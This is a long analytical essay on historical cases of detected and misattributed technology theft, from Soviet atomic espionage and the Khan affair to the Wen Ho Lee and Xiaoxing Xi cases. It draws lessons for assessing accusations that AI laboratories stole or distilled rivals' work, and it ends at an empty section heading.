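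The estimate of July 1949 kept mid-1953 as the most probable date, although the analysts now had better information. A reactor that makes plutonium for bombs needs either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons. In a covering note to the estimate, the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee (1949) reported definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme and not even "low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. With heavy water alone, the Soviets could not have made enough plutonium before mid-1951. But they had chosen graphite, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains. The United States had no agents inside the country, so its analysts were unlikely to hear about graphite whether or not the Soviets were making it, and the lack of rumours was very weak evidence. The committee did concede that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor.

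The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from the test. According to Burr (2009), a CIA paper issued on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The analysts had already had strong evidence against their uranium assumption for more than two years. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the works had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from ore. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Steury says that so much calcium of that purity could have no other use. It was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and shipping papers later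 showed some of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow. In June 1947 the analysts noted that known Soviet uranium reserves could not support a programme that large. They kept their figure for the reserves and concluded that the programme was going badly.

A key assumptions check could have caught this without hindsight. The forecast depended on the assumption that the Soviet Union had little uranium, which rested on geological surveys from before the war, when uranium was used mainly to make yellow pigment and few people had looked for it. Suppose an analyst had allowed a 10 percent chance that the surveys had missed a great deal. She might put the probability of calcium orders on this scale at 50 percent if the Soviets had plenty of uranium and 2 percent if they did not. That is a likelihood ratio of 25, which would have raised the chance of plentiful uranium from 10 to 74 percent. These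 numbers are invented, but the calcium orders should have changed her estimate unless she was extraordinarily confident in the prewar surveys.

The analysts also came close to the right date and then moved away from it. In a June 1947 report, they considered a worst case in which the Soviets had just started a small experimental reactor and would proceed at the American pace. The Americans had taken two years and seven months to get from that stage to a bomb, so the earliest Soviet date was January 1950. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, dates the reactor's start to December 1946. Counting from then gives July 1949, only weeks before the actual test. The close match is partly luck, but assuming the American pace, though a kind of mirror-imaging, would have served the CIA better than its belief in a uranium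 shortage.

The CIA was misled in part by accurate information. Its July 1948 memorandum to Truman, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reports that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. But Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had at first planned to have bombs in 1947, so the project could disappoint Stalin and still be years ahead of the American forecast.

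Correcting the uranium figure would have improved the estimated date, but it would not have revealed that the Soviets had stolen the design. Dust from the test came closer to revealing the theft, because American scientists concluded from it that the bomb had a plutonium core surrounded by uranium, like the one dropped on Nagasaki. At a closed hearing that October, Senator Edwin Johnson asked why the Soviets would hit on the best method "without a little assistance". The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, replied that Soviet science was highly proficient, which was true. The plutonium was also weak evidence of theft, because the American government had published a general account of its project in 1945.

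Investigators found the spy through Soviet wartime telegrams that American codebreakers had been working to decrypt. In 1949 these pointed to Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. The decrypted telegrams were too secret to use in court, so a prosecution depended on a confession, which Fuchs gave to a British interrogator in January 1950. Steury notes that in July 1950 the CIA's analysts still did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

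### What the atomic spies contributed

According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Fuchs explained implosion to the Soviets, the method of setting off a bomb by squeezing its core with conventional explosives, and gave them a sketch of the American bomb with important dimensions. He also warned them that plutonium tends to fission spontaneously, which they could not have discovered themselves because they had no samples to test. Holloway says that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium design, though probably not an exact one. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

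Even so, the theft saved less time than this might suggest. According to Carnegie Quarterly's review of Holloway's book, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Burr says the intelligence saved a year or two, but he also cites Holloway, so the two estimates are not independent. Holloway bases his estimate on the strong physicists the Soviet Union already had. In 1941, two of them calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material. Much the same conclusion had persuaded the British government that a bomb was feasible.

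Holloway was also struck by how much the project depended on its uranium supply. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some capacity in 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Kurchatov estimated that finding 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Gordin also lists the uranium shortage among the things that most delayed the Soviets.

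If uranium limited how soon the bomb could be ready, a stolen design could save only so much time. Suppose, with invented figures, that designing the bomb takes six years without spies and three with them, while producing the plutonium takes four years either way. Spying then shortens the design work by three years but the whole project by only two, from six years to four. If the plutonium took six years, the stolen design would save no time. Spies can also help with producing the plutonium.

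An analyst would therefore have to decide whether to measure the copied material's contribution to the design or the time it saved. It was the main contribution to the design of the first Soviet bomb, but on any of Holloway's dates it saved less than half of the time the Soviets would otherwise have needed after August 1945. Much of the American shock came from a bad forecast, and a rival's beating a bad forecast is not by itself evidence of theft.

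### The Farewell documents

In the atomic case, analysts at least knew that the Soviets were working on a bomb. In the 1970s, the American government hardly looked at Soviet theft of other technology until someone gave it records of the theft.

Vladimir Vetrov was a KGB colonel and engineer who evaluated technical secrets collected in the West. In 1981 French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, obtained some 4,000 KGB documents he had photographed. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July. Weiss describes the documents' contents in *The Farewell Dossier*. In 1970 the KGB had set up a new department, Directorate T, to obtain Western research, with an operating arm called Line X. Vetrov named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and provided more than 100 leads for identifying the people they had recruited. Line X had met two-thirds to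 three-quarters of its collection targets, and the Western technology it obtained included radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

Gus Weiss, an economist on the White House staff, had suspected for years that the Soviets were stealing American technology. He had noticed that about a third of a 100-member Soviet farming delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A group of leading Soviet computer and electronics specialists had obtained visas to visit a watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to see nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm, which left the Pentagon no time to object. On a tour of Boeing, one visitor had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

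None of this was conclusive. The KGB also sent officers abroad to monitor Soviet travellers, so there was more than one possible reason for their presence among the farmers. The change of itinerary was stronger evidence, because people who were really interested in watches would have had no reason to ask for it.

When Weiss and a few colleagues asked intelligence officials for help, the replies included "no evidence", "not usual Soviet practice" and "no sources". The lack of sources explains the lack of evidence. In the early 1970s no American agency had instructions to collect intelligence on the theft of technology, so an analyst could not have expected to see much evidence of a large programme even if one existed. Analysts would have noticed this if they had applied Heuer's second step. That would have given the agencies a reason to start looking, which took little effort, though it would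 not have proved Weiss right.

The claim about Soviet practice was a base rate, and it was wrong. The Soviet Union had already stolen atomic secrets, copied the B-29 as the Tu-4, and copied a Rolls-Royce jet engine for one of its fighters. Officials who used that record as their reference class would have considered a new collection programme quite ordinary.

Under President Carter, the CIA had already begun reporting that Western computers were ending up in Soviet defence industries, and it had assigned staff to the problem. The surprise in 1981 was the size and organisation of the effort, which nobody could have worked out from a few suspicious visits.

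Analysts could not have inferred the theft from Soviet products either, because many of them were still poor. Weiss writes that Soviet computers and microelectronics were more than a decade behind Western ones when Directorate T began work, and he quotes Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who put the gap at 15 years. A rival can therefore steal on an enormous scale without catching up, especially if its factories cannot reproduce what its spies bring home. An analyst who investigated theft only after a rival had caught up would have missed the Soviet programme.

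Most of this story depends on Weiss. His article is the source for the officials' replies and for the share of targets that Line X met. That figure presumably comes from the KGB's own reports and may overstate its officers' success. Weiss had spent years warning about the problem, so he had reason to present the documents as proof that he was right. Later accounts are not always independent of his. For example, Oleson (2024) cites Weiss when describing Directorate T in *Farewell Dossier*.

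The claims about what the Americans did next need even more caution. Weiss says that he proposed feeding faulty technology to Line X, that the CIA planted defective computer chips and turbines for it to acquire, and that the Soviets never detected the operation. William Safire, a columnist who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, went further in the Taipei Times (2004) and credited the campaign with a huge explosion in Siberia. Weiss's article mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion.

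### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

People noticed Abdul Qadeer Khan while he was still stealing centrifuge secrets in the Netherlands. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, joined the Dutch company FDO in 1972. FDO was a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German venture that enriched uranium in gas centrifuges. Enriched uranium can fuel power stations or bombs. According to *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file on the affair, a misunderstanding gave Khan access to secret documents beyond his clearance. He spent 16 days translating details of an advanced German centrifuge. He could take documents home, where his wife helped to translate them, and someone saw him in the production area with a writing pad.

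Any one of these facts might have been innocent, since translators carry writing pads and take work home, but there were also signs outside the plant. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) dates Pakistan's first purchases to August 1975, when a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Khan's employer moved him off enrichment work in October. He left for Pakistan in December, as Dutch suspicions were growing, according to *Peddling Peril* (Simon & Schuster).

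The British file shows no reason to suspect Khan before 1975 and records that the gravity of his actions became known in 1979. Between those years, he wrote to former colleagues for more information and was able to visit the Netherlands again. A Dutch company also sold Pakistan 6,200 special steel tubes suitable for centrifuges. *The Khan Affair*, from the National Security Archive, includes a 1980 American embassy cable reporting that a law student had identified the supplier and named it in a university newspaper. A Dutch government report to parliament earlier that year had omitted the name.

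Listing indicators in advance would probably have helped most here. Moving Khan to other work protected only the secrets he had not yet seen. In October 1975 a security officer could also have assumed that he had already passed on the designs, and asked what Pakistan would have to do next. Pakistan would have had to buy inverters, special tubes and other parts it could not yet make, and Khan knew many of the likely suppliers from his work. An officer who had given customs officials and those suppliers a list of the parts would have been well placed to recognise the order for the tubes when it arrived.

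The Dutch may also have underestimated what Pakistan could do with the designs. The British file suggests that officials may not have regarded Pakistan as a proliferation risk at the time, although earlier American research had given them reason to. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a Union Carbide study that found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, and could do so sooner with foreign help.

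By another account, this was more a decision than a failure of analysis. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to detain Khan so that it could keep watching him. According to Expatica, he recalled that American officials thought in 1975 that cutting off Khan's access to Urenco would be enough. The Carnegie Endowment also records two American requests not to arrest him, but dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s. *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), from the Dutch political party SP, says that Khan's colleague Frits Veerman warned the Dutch security service, which already knew. If Lubbers is right, officials detected the spying but misjudged how much damage Khan could still do.

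The courts never settled the case. Dawn reports that a Dutch judge sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, and that an appeal court quashed the verdict because of procedural errors. An analyst who counted only standing convictions would miss one of the most consequential technology thefts of the century.

### How the thefts came to light

| Case | What revealed the theft | What outsiders could learn from the product |
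|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Decrypted telegrams, then Fuchs's confession | It resembled the American bomb, but the Soviets might have chosen the same materials themselves |
| Soviet technology collection | Documents from Vetrov, an insider | Soviet electronics were still far behind |
| Centrifuge designs | Suspicions at work and Pakistan's purchases of parts | Specialists later found Dutch features in Pakistan's centrifuge |

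In all three cases, the decisive evidence came from people and records. In Khan's case, the product also provided some evidence. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign group, cites research by the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel* which found that Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge resembled a Dutch model in details such as its four rotor-tube segments. But examiners need access to a machine to see such details, and by the time they could have examined one, Khan had long since gone home. Copying was discovered sooner in the case of the Tu-4 because the Soviets flew a copy of an entire aircraft in front of foreign observers, and in the case of Sinovel's turbine because AMSC had built a time limit into the software.

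This comparison leaves out undetected thefts, as do the counts of espionage. But the cases show that a theft can stay hidden for years even when the victim can examine the product or dust from it.

For AI, this matters most when a rival steals research secrets. If an engineer tells a rival which of ten training methods worked, the rival still trains its own model, and outsiders who test that model will probably find no trace of the leader's work. Distillation, in which the rival trains on the outputs of the leader's model, is easier to trace because the leader's access logs may record the rival's questions and the rival's model may repeat distinctive phrases. Public accusations will therefore tend to be about distillation, whether or not it is the most damaging form of copying. An analyst should not conclude from this that theft of secrets is rare.

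The Soviet project also shows that honest witnesses can be wrong about where a capability came from. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists about the espionage, so he presented what he had learned as his own ideas and let them do the experiments. He gained a reputation for intuition. Many of the scientists believed for decades that they had done the work independently, and they had notebooks recording real experiments. Researchers at an accused AI laboratory could be sincerely mistaken in the same way. An examiner should ask who chose each line of research and why, as well as whether the experiments took place.

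A laboratory checking whether it has lost secrets usually learns more from its own records than from the rival's model. It can check who opened which files and whether they needed them, and it can make it safe for employees to do as Veerman did and report a colleague. It can also work out what a thief would have to buy or build next, though a rival AI laboratory may not need to buy anything unusual.

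Even good investigators may be too slow. Fuchs confessed about five years after he described the plutonium bomb, Vetrov's documents arrived eleven years after the KGB set up Directorate T, and about four years passed between Khan's departure and the discovery of how much harm he had done. AI models often lead their rivals by only a few months, so proof of a theft could arrive several model generations too late to affect the response. Officials who act before they have proof should record their reasons, so they can correct the judgement if a defector or a confession turns up later.

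## Cases in which independent work was called theft

In September 1995, a panel of American experts concluded that China had obtained secret information about the W-88, the newest American nuclear warhead. The panel also thought China might have made its recent progress in warhead design by itself. The FBI, which had to find the leak, never received these conclusions. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, gave it a different account. The FBI then investigated "the wrong crime" for almost three years, according to *The Predicate*, a chapter of the Department of Justice review that the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows led after the affair became public in 1999.

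This is a mixed case, because China did take something. The errors were about how much it took, how much that helped, and who was responsible.

### The document from the walk-in

The W-88 is a two-stage weapon, in which a first nuclear explosion compresses and ignites a second. According to Garwin in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, it fits into a cone less than six feet tall and 22 inches wide at the base, and explodes with about 30 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. China had reason to want small warheads because they can go on mobile missiles that an enemy would struggle to destroy on the ground.

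China tested smaller warheads between 1992 and 1996, which made some American analysts suspicious. In 1995, a "walk-in" (someone who volunteers information to a foreign intelligence service) gave the CIA a secret Chinese document. The document dated from 1988 and contained design information on the W-88 and technical information on five other American warheads (Kan 2000, *China*).

The document's origin was doubtful. A congressional committee later reported that Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in. Kan lists several proposed explanations. China may have wanted to make its nuclear arsenal look more credible, to set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or to build up the walk-in's reputation for later use. It may also have blundered. A rival of China could have planted the papers, or the walk-in could have sold them for money.

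Most of these explanations make little difference to whether China had American secrets. If the document was really Chinese and contained unpublished facts, someone had leaked them. That inference would fail only if a rival had planted the document, which would show that the rival had the secrets. The document was therefore good evidence that China had taken something, but much weaker evidence of where the leak had occurred or how much it had helped China's designers.

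### How the panel's doubts were lost

The Energy Department's intelligence chief, Notra Trulock, assembled the panel from scientists who had designed and tested dozens of warheads and intelligence analysts who knew the reports but had never designed a weapon. One participant called the two groups "voting members and tire kickers". After four meetings and arguments over individual words, they agreed on a summary of nine short points, though one member dissented from two of them.

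Censors have blacked out much of the summary, but the Department of Justice review describes its main conclusions: the loss was definite but limited, it had helped China learn what was achievable and avoid dead ends, and China's advance "may have occurred indigenously".

The FBI could have learned of these doubts from its own files. In August 1995 an agent in New Mexico reported second-hand that people at the CIA and the Livermore laboratory thought China could reasonably have done the work alone, while people at the Los Alamos laboratory disagreed. In October he reported that unaided work was possible but not probable, and that nobody could trace the leak to a particular laboratory. The October cable suggests that the experts leaned towards the view that China had some outside help, but neither cable supports a confident finding that it developed a modern warhead by copying.

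On 31 October, Energy Department officials briefed the FBI without inviting any of the weapons designers or handing over the summary. The review found the officials presented one person's view as the panel's unanimous conclusion. The FBI assumed the department had the relevant expertise and did not ask to see the reasoning.

Later checks repeated the mistake. In July 1996 the CIA warned the FBI about the walk-in, and the FBI suspended its investigation. Three weeks later a small group at the Energy Department reaffirmed its position, and the FBI resumed. The CIA wrote its own assessment of China's warhead programme in 1997, but its analysts had two weeks and did not interview the panel. They attached an FBI summary that repeated what the Energy Department had told the FBI. Readers might have thought that three agencies agreed, when all three had relied on one briefing for that claim. A matrix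 column for the original source, as in the Brook example, would have exposed this.

The simplest safeguard would have been to send the nine points to the FBI with one of the designers who wrote them. When FBI agents finally visited the Sandia laboratory in March 1999, they happened to speak to a member of the panel and began to realize that they had misunderstood its findings.

### From seventy travellers to one suspect

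While the panel was finishing, the Energy Department began looking for the person responsible. The Department of Justice's *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* describes the search. Over eight months the investigators made four trips, interviewed three people besides the laboratories' own security officers, and spent two weeks each at Los Alamos and Livermore reading records. At Los Alamos they listed 70 employees who had travelled to China, then narrowed the list to those who also had access to the W-88.

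But the information had spread far beyond Los Alamos. Engineers at Sandia had turned the design into a usable weapon, the Navy had deployed it, and contractors had worked on it. A Los Alamos scientist told the investigators that a large number of people had access during development, but the remark was missing from every draft of their report that Bellows's team could find. The investigators ruled out Livermore after a scientist there misunderstood their question and answered a different one.

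An experienced FBI agent helping with the inquiry saw the gap, and in March 1996 he wrote a plan for the remaining work. Almost half of the plan dealt with who else could have had the information, and it named six more places to examine. The FBI then reassigned him, and someone at the Energy Department removed his plan from the report. A signed 89-page draft, marked "pending", said that investigators still had to review records elsewhere. The version that reached the FBI in May was 41 pages long and marked "closed". It named Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, and his wife Sylvia as "the most logical suspects".

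The report said that Lee was the only person the inquiry had identified with "opportunity, motivation and LEGITIMATE access". His supposed motive was a wish to raise his standing with senior Chinese officials. As the Department of Justice review points out, anyone who betrayed secrets to China could expect that, so the motive did not narrow the list of suspects. Others had both worked on the W-88 and travelled to China, and Lee was the only suspect partly because the inquiry had stopped looking for more.

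The likelihood that a suspect is the source depends heavily on the length of the list. Suppose that exactly one person on it is the source, and that a record like Lee's is ten times as common among spies as among innocent employees. If the list has three names, as some drafts did, Lee is 83 percent likely to be the source. If it has 300, which was quite possible according to one FBI estimate in 1999, he is about 3 percent likely to be. Apart from the list lengths, these figures are invented, but no plausible ratio would have made up for leaving out most of the candidates.

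The FBI had good reasons to investigate Lee. He had met Chinese nuclear scientists on two trips to China, and the bureau already had an inquiry open on him. The review found no evidence that racial bias had led to his selection, and rejected an allegation that the inquiry was meant to single out a Chinese American. It concluded that Lee had attracted suspicion before the inquiry began, and that the investigators then dismissed the alternatives without good reason.

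### What happened to Wen Ho Lee

In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with mishandling nuclear weapons information. They had found that he had copied secret computer codes, which simulate nuclear explosions, from a protected system to an open one and onto portable tapes. Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe* reports that he faced 59 counts and spent nine months in solitary confinement. The government's case then collapsed, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count. The judge, James Parker, apologised for the conditions of his detention. Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying, and he denied giving information to China.

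The main suspect in the W-88 case had committed an offence other than leaking the warhead design, and investigators found it only because they were already looking at him. His guilty plea is not evidence that he leaked the design.

Investigators concentrated on Lee but still failed to protect the laboratory from him. According to the Department of Justice's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*, the FBI could have searched his computer files at any time from 1996 to 1998 but did not. He made one of his most significant copies in 1997. He kept his access to secrets throughout most of the investigation because the FBI at first feared that removing it would alert him, and the Energy Department later ignored the FBI director's advice that it need not wait to do so.

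The original leak also went unsolved. Investigators had accused the wrong person, so for several years nobody looked for whoever was responsible. In April 1999 the FBI began a wider investigation. By October 2000, Kan reports, it had shifted towards the Pentagon and its contractors, because intelligence agencies had concluded that Chinese spies had obtained more missile secrets than warhead secrets.

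### How much did the secrets help China?

The public argument was mostly about how much stolen secrets had contributed to China's nuclear weapons. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to examine whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. The committee turned to nuclear secrets in October and heard testimony about them on only two days. Its declassified report of May 1999 made much larger claims than the weapons panel had.

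The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* summarises the Cox Committee's claims that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. The committee said the theft gave China design information "on a par with our own" and had let it advance in a handful of years from 1950s strategic nuclear capabilities to modern designs. But according to the same report, it was hard to judge how far the losses had accelerated China's programme, "because so much is unknown".

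All nine committee members approved the Cox report, but one of them, John Spratt, thought parts of it went too far. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, Spratt writes that the committee relied on a few witnesses who lacked the technical background to assess the losses, and that it did not check their testimony with weapons experts at the laboratories. He says the government knew of lost design data for only two warheads, the W-88 and the older W-70, a "neutron bomb" that kills mainly by radiation. For four others, the Chinese had classified information such as the ratio of weight to explosive yield, but not designs. "Information on seven warheads" was therefore true in a sense, but misleading to anyone who took it to mean seven designs.

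A month before the Cox report's public release, the intelligence agencies published the main findings of their own assessment. Robert Walpole, who led it, told his team to separate what it knew, what it did not know, what it could not know, what it judged from evidence and what it speculated from experience. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) reports that espionage had given China classified information that "probably accelerated" its development of future weapons by helping it concentrate on promising designs and avoid poor ones. China had also learned from foreign scientists, conferences, publications, leaks to the press, declassified American documents and its own research. The agencies concluded that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined."

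These two findings are compatible, but the second limits what anyone can conclude from the first. If espionage accelerated the work, it probably contributed something, but the assessment gives no basis for deciding whether that contribution was minor or the main one, or whether it saved six months or ten years. The agencies also saw no sign that China had yet modernised its deployed missile force as a result.

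Admiral David Jeremiah, who had investigated the failure to foresee India's nuclear tests, led an outside panel that reviewed the assessment. Its members included a former national security adviser and a former director of Livermore. They agreed with the findings, and the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) records that they also worried the agencies had too few analysts with technical and language skills. Their agreement adds some confidence, but they only read the team's report and questioned the team, and did not carry out a second assessment.

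That December, scholars working with Stanford University published a critique of the Cox report, titled *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). They objected that the Cox report never made clear how much China had learned by itself or from public sources, and that it offered no information tracing any Chinese weapon to American designs. In the chapter on warheads, Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had long advised the government on arms control, argued that even if China deployed new weapons, nobody could tell how much theft had contributed to them.

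Nicholas Rostow, who had been the committee's deputy staff director, replied that almost all its important findings rested on classified information. He also accused the critics of 50 factual errors, and they made at least one, dating the damage assessment's finding to 1998 in their summary. His main point is partly fair, because outsiders cannot show that a claim lacks evidence when they are not allowed to see the evidence. But Spratt had heard the secret testimony and still thought the claim of parity was wrong, and the damage assessment team could not apportion the credit even with the intelligence agencies' files.

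China's earlier record supports the possibility of independent work. It tested its first hydrogen bomb little more than two years after its first atomic bomb, and had carried out 45 nuclear tests by 1996. Garwin, who had worked on American thermonuclear weapons, saw no reason to think China could not have built adequate small warheads from its own technology and declassified information. He also doubted that China would ever want to reproduce the W-88, whose narrow shape allows high accuracy that China did not need. This is a good argument that theft was unnecessary, but it does not show that China made no use of what it took.

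An analyst could have avoided much of the confusion by judging separately whether anything was taken, whether it was used, and how much it contributed. The evidence of taking was strong, the evidence of use was indirect, and the size of the contribution was unknown. Instead, the strong evidence of taking made the rest of the accusation seem more credible.

### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

Suspicion about the Soviet hydrogen bomb began with Klaus Fuchs, the spy who had given the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb. In April 1946 he had also attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on the "Super", the hydrogen bomb that Edward Teller hoped to build. He and the mathematician John von Neumann had proposed a way to ignite it. When Britain arrested Fuchs in February 1950, American officials had to assume that Moscow knew everything he knew.

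Some, including Brigadier General Herbert Loper, who worked on atomic weapons at the Pentagon, assumed more than that. Within two weeks of the arrest, Loper warned that the Soviet Union might already be producing hydrogen bombs. His memorandum helped persuade President Truman to make the American programme more urgent that March.

But the Americans did not know how to build the Super. They planned to use an atomic bomb to heat one end of a tube of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and hoped fusion would spread along the tube. Calculations in 1950 indicated that it would die out. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find the method that worked until early 1951. In that method, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate container of fuel before the fuel ignites. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946 and was in a British prison by the time they found it.

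A timeline of when Fuchs had access and what Los Alamos knew at each date would have weakened Loper's inference, because the laboratory had the same information and far more, and was still failing. Hans Bethe, who had led its theoretical work during the war, made this argument in 1952. He wrote that the ideas of 1946 had proved wrong on every important point, and that anyone who followed Fuchs's information would have failed in the same way. Teller disagreed, answering that the 1946 conference had already discussed compression by radiation, with Fuchs in the room.

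The Soviet designers did follow the American idea for years. Yakov Zeldovich's group worked on a tube of deuterium until early 1954, and Andrei Sakharov, who joined the project in 1948, later wrote that he believed this design had come from espionage. So the stolen material may well have delayed the project.

Sakharov proposed a different design in 1948, a ball of alternating layers of uranium and hydrogen fuel compressed by conventional explosives. His colleague Vitaly Ginzburg suggested a solid fuel, lithium deuteride. The Soviet Union tested this "layer cake" on 12 August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. Teller had thought of a similar design in 1946, but about two months after Fuchs left Los Alamos, so the Soviet design was plausibly developed independently. Bethe and other American scientists studied dust from the Soviet test and concluded that the bomb did not use Teller and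 Ulam's 1951 method.

In the spring of 1954, Soviet designers arrived at the idea of using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a second stage, and they tested it in November 1955. Sakharov recalled that several people had reached the idea at about the same time. A note that he and Zeldovich wrote in January 1954 already proposes compressing a second stage with an atomic bomb, but does not yet rely on radiation to do it. One would expect such a false start from people working out the idea themselves, though a vague hint from outside could also produce it.

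In 1990 Daniel Hirsch, a specialist in nuclear policy, and William Mathews, an astrophysicist, suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Americans had given the secret away by testing their bomb. The Americans exploded their first two-stage bomb, Mike, in the Pacific in November 1952. Its fuel was so dense that some uranium atoms absorbed many neutrons in an instant, and American chemists found two new elements in the debris. Hirsch and Mathews argued that Soviet scientists could have collected the same fallout and worked out from it that the fuel had been enormously compressed.

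Yulii Khariton, who had directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, denied this. He said that Soviet work on foreign fallout was not yet good enough to give useful results. Sakharov's account supports him. Sakharov and a colleague gathered boxes of fresh snow after the American test, but a chemist who was upset about something else poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

Khariton and Sakharov had an interest in claiming the credit, and someone else may have had a better sample than the one that was lost. In November 1953, a year after Mike, the Soviet government ordered a larger version of the layer cake, which is stronger evidence against the fallout hypothesis. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance of this order if Soviet scientists had already learned the secret from the fallout, and an 80 percent chance if they had not. The order would then count against the hypothesis by 8 to 1.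 These percentages are guesses, but the order would have been odd if the scientists already had a much better design.

Fuchs is harder to dismiss as a source. In 1996 the Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov, drawing on the archives, disclosed that Fuchs had passed on the 1946 ignition scheme in 1948. The scheme used radiation to compress a small part of the fuel. The Soviet leadership asked Khariton and others to assess the material, but nobody in Moscow seems to have grasped its importance then, just as nobody at Los Alamos did for five years. Whether someone remembered it in 1954 remains in dispute. An untraced leak is also possible, because the American physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper on the hydrogen bomb on a train in January 1953, but no evidence has emerged that it reached the Soviet Union.

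On balance, the evidence suggests that Soviet designers developed the layer cake independently and that espionage contributed little or nothing to their two-stage bomb. Knowing that the Americans had exploded something so powerful may have helped them more than espionage did, because it showed them that a much better method existed.

### Xiaoxing Xi and the pocket heater

FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, at his home in May 2015, and the facts of his case emerged within months. Prosecutors accused him of sending colleagues in China the design of a "pocket heater", a device that the American company Superconductor Technologies used to make thin films of magnesium diboride. This material conducts electricity without resistance at very low temperatures. Xi faced four counts of wire fraud and up to 80 years in prison.

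Xi had worked with a pocket heater and had signed an agreement not to copy or share it. In 2010 he e-mailed drawings of a heating device to China, and he had discussed working with Chinese institutions. To someone who did not know the field, the e-mails seemed to prove that he had broken the agreement.

But the drawings showed a different heater. That August, Xi's lawyer, Peter Zeidenberg, gave prosecutors sworn statements from physicists. *The New York Times* reported at the time that one came from Ward Ruby, who had helped invent the pocket heater and said the drawings did not show one. Prosecutors dropped the charges in September, saying only that they had received additional information.

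They could have learned this before the arrest. An investigator testing the accusation would have asked Ruby which features distinguish a pocket heater from other heaters, listed them, and then looked for them in the drawings. Both devices heat a sample, so a general resemblance has almost no diagnostic value. Without such a list, the agreement Xi had signed seemed to be evidence that the drawings were of a pocket heater, although it could only show what he had promised not to send.

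Xi temporarily lost his post as department head and had large legal bills. He later sued, alleging that an FBI agent had misrepresented the evidence. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed part of the suit to continue.

### Access, motive and the missing expert

Lee, Fuchs and Xi all had access to secrets, which was reason enough to look at them. But once an investigator has limited the search to people with access, access no longer helps distinguish among them. Motive was little better as evidence, because every government with an atomic bomb had reason to want a hydrogen bomb, and physicists routinely seek foreign collaborators. In each case, investigators or officials showed that a theft was possible and then treated that as a large part of the proof that it had happened.

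People who knew the technology in detail could have corrected these errors. The weapons panel finished in time, but officials replaced its findings with their own. Bethe explained the weakness in the case about Fuchs two years after Loper's warning had influenced policy. The prosecutors received Ruby's statement from the defence, and only after Xi's arrest. An agency can reduce the risk that expert findings are replaced or arrive too late by having the experts write and sign their own summary, including any dissent, and brief investigators in person. It should also ask the experts how the accused could have done the work without the allegedly stolen secrets.

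Experts' judgments need checking too. American experts once insisted that nobody could build a fighter as good as the one Japan had. In 1995 the weapons panel underestimated how many organisations had documents about the W-88. According to the FBI's cable, people at Los Alamos, where the W-88 was designed, doubted that China could have managed alone, while people at Livermore, its American competitor, found it easier to believe. This account is second-hand and covers only a few people, but designers may well overestimate how hard their own ideas are to find. A government judging an AI laboratory's accusation should therefore hear from that laboratory's engineers, who know what is distinctive about their model, and from engineers elsewhere who have tried to solve the same problem.

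## A worked assessment of the Kimi K3 accusation

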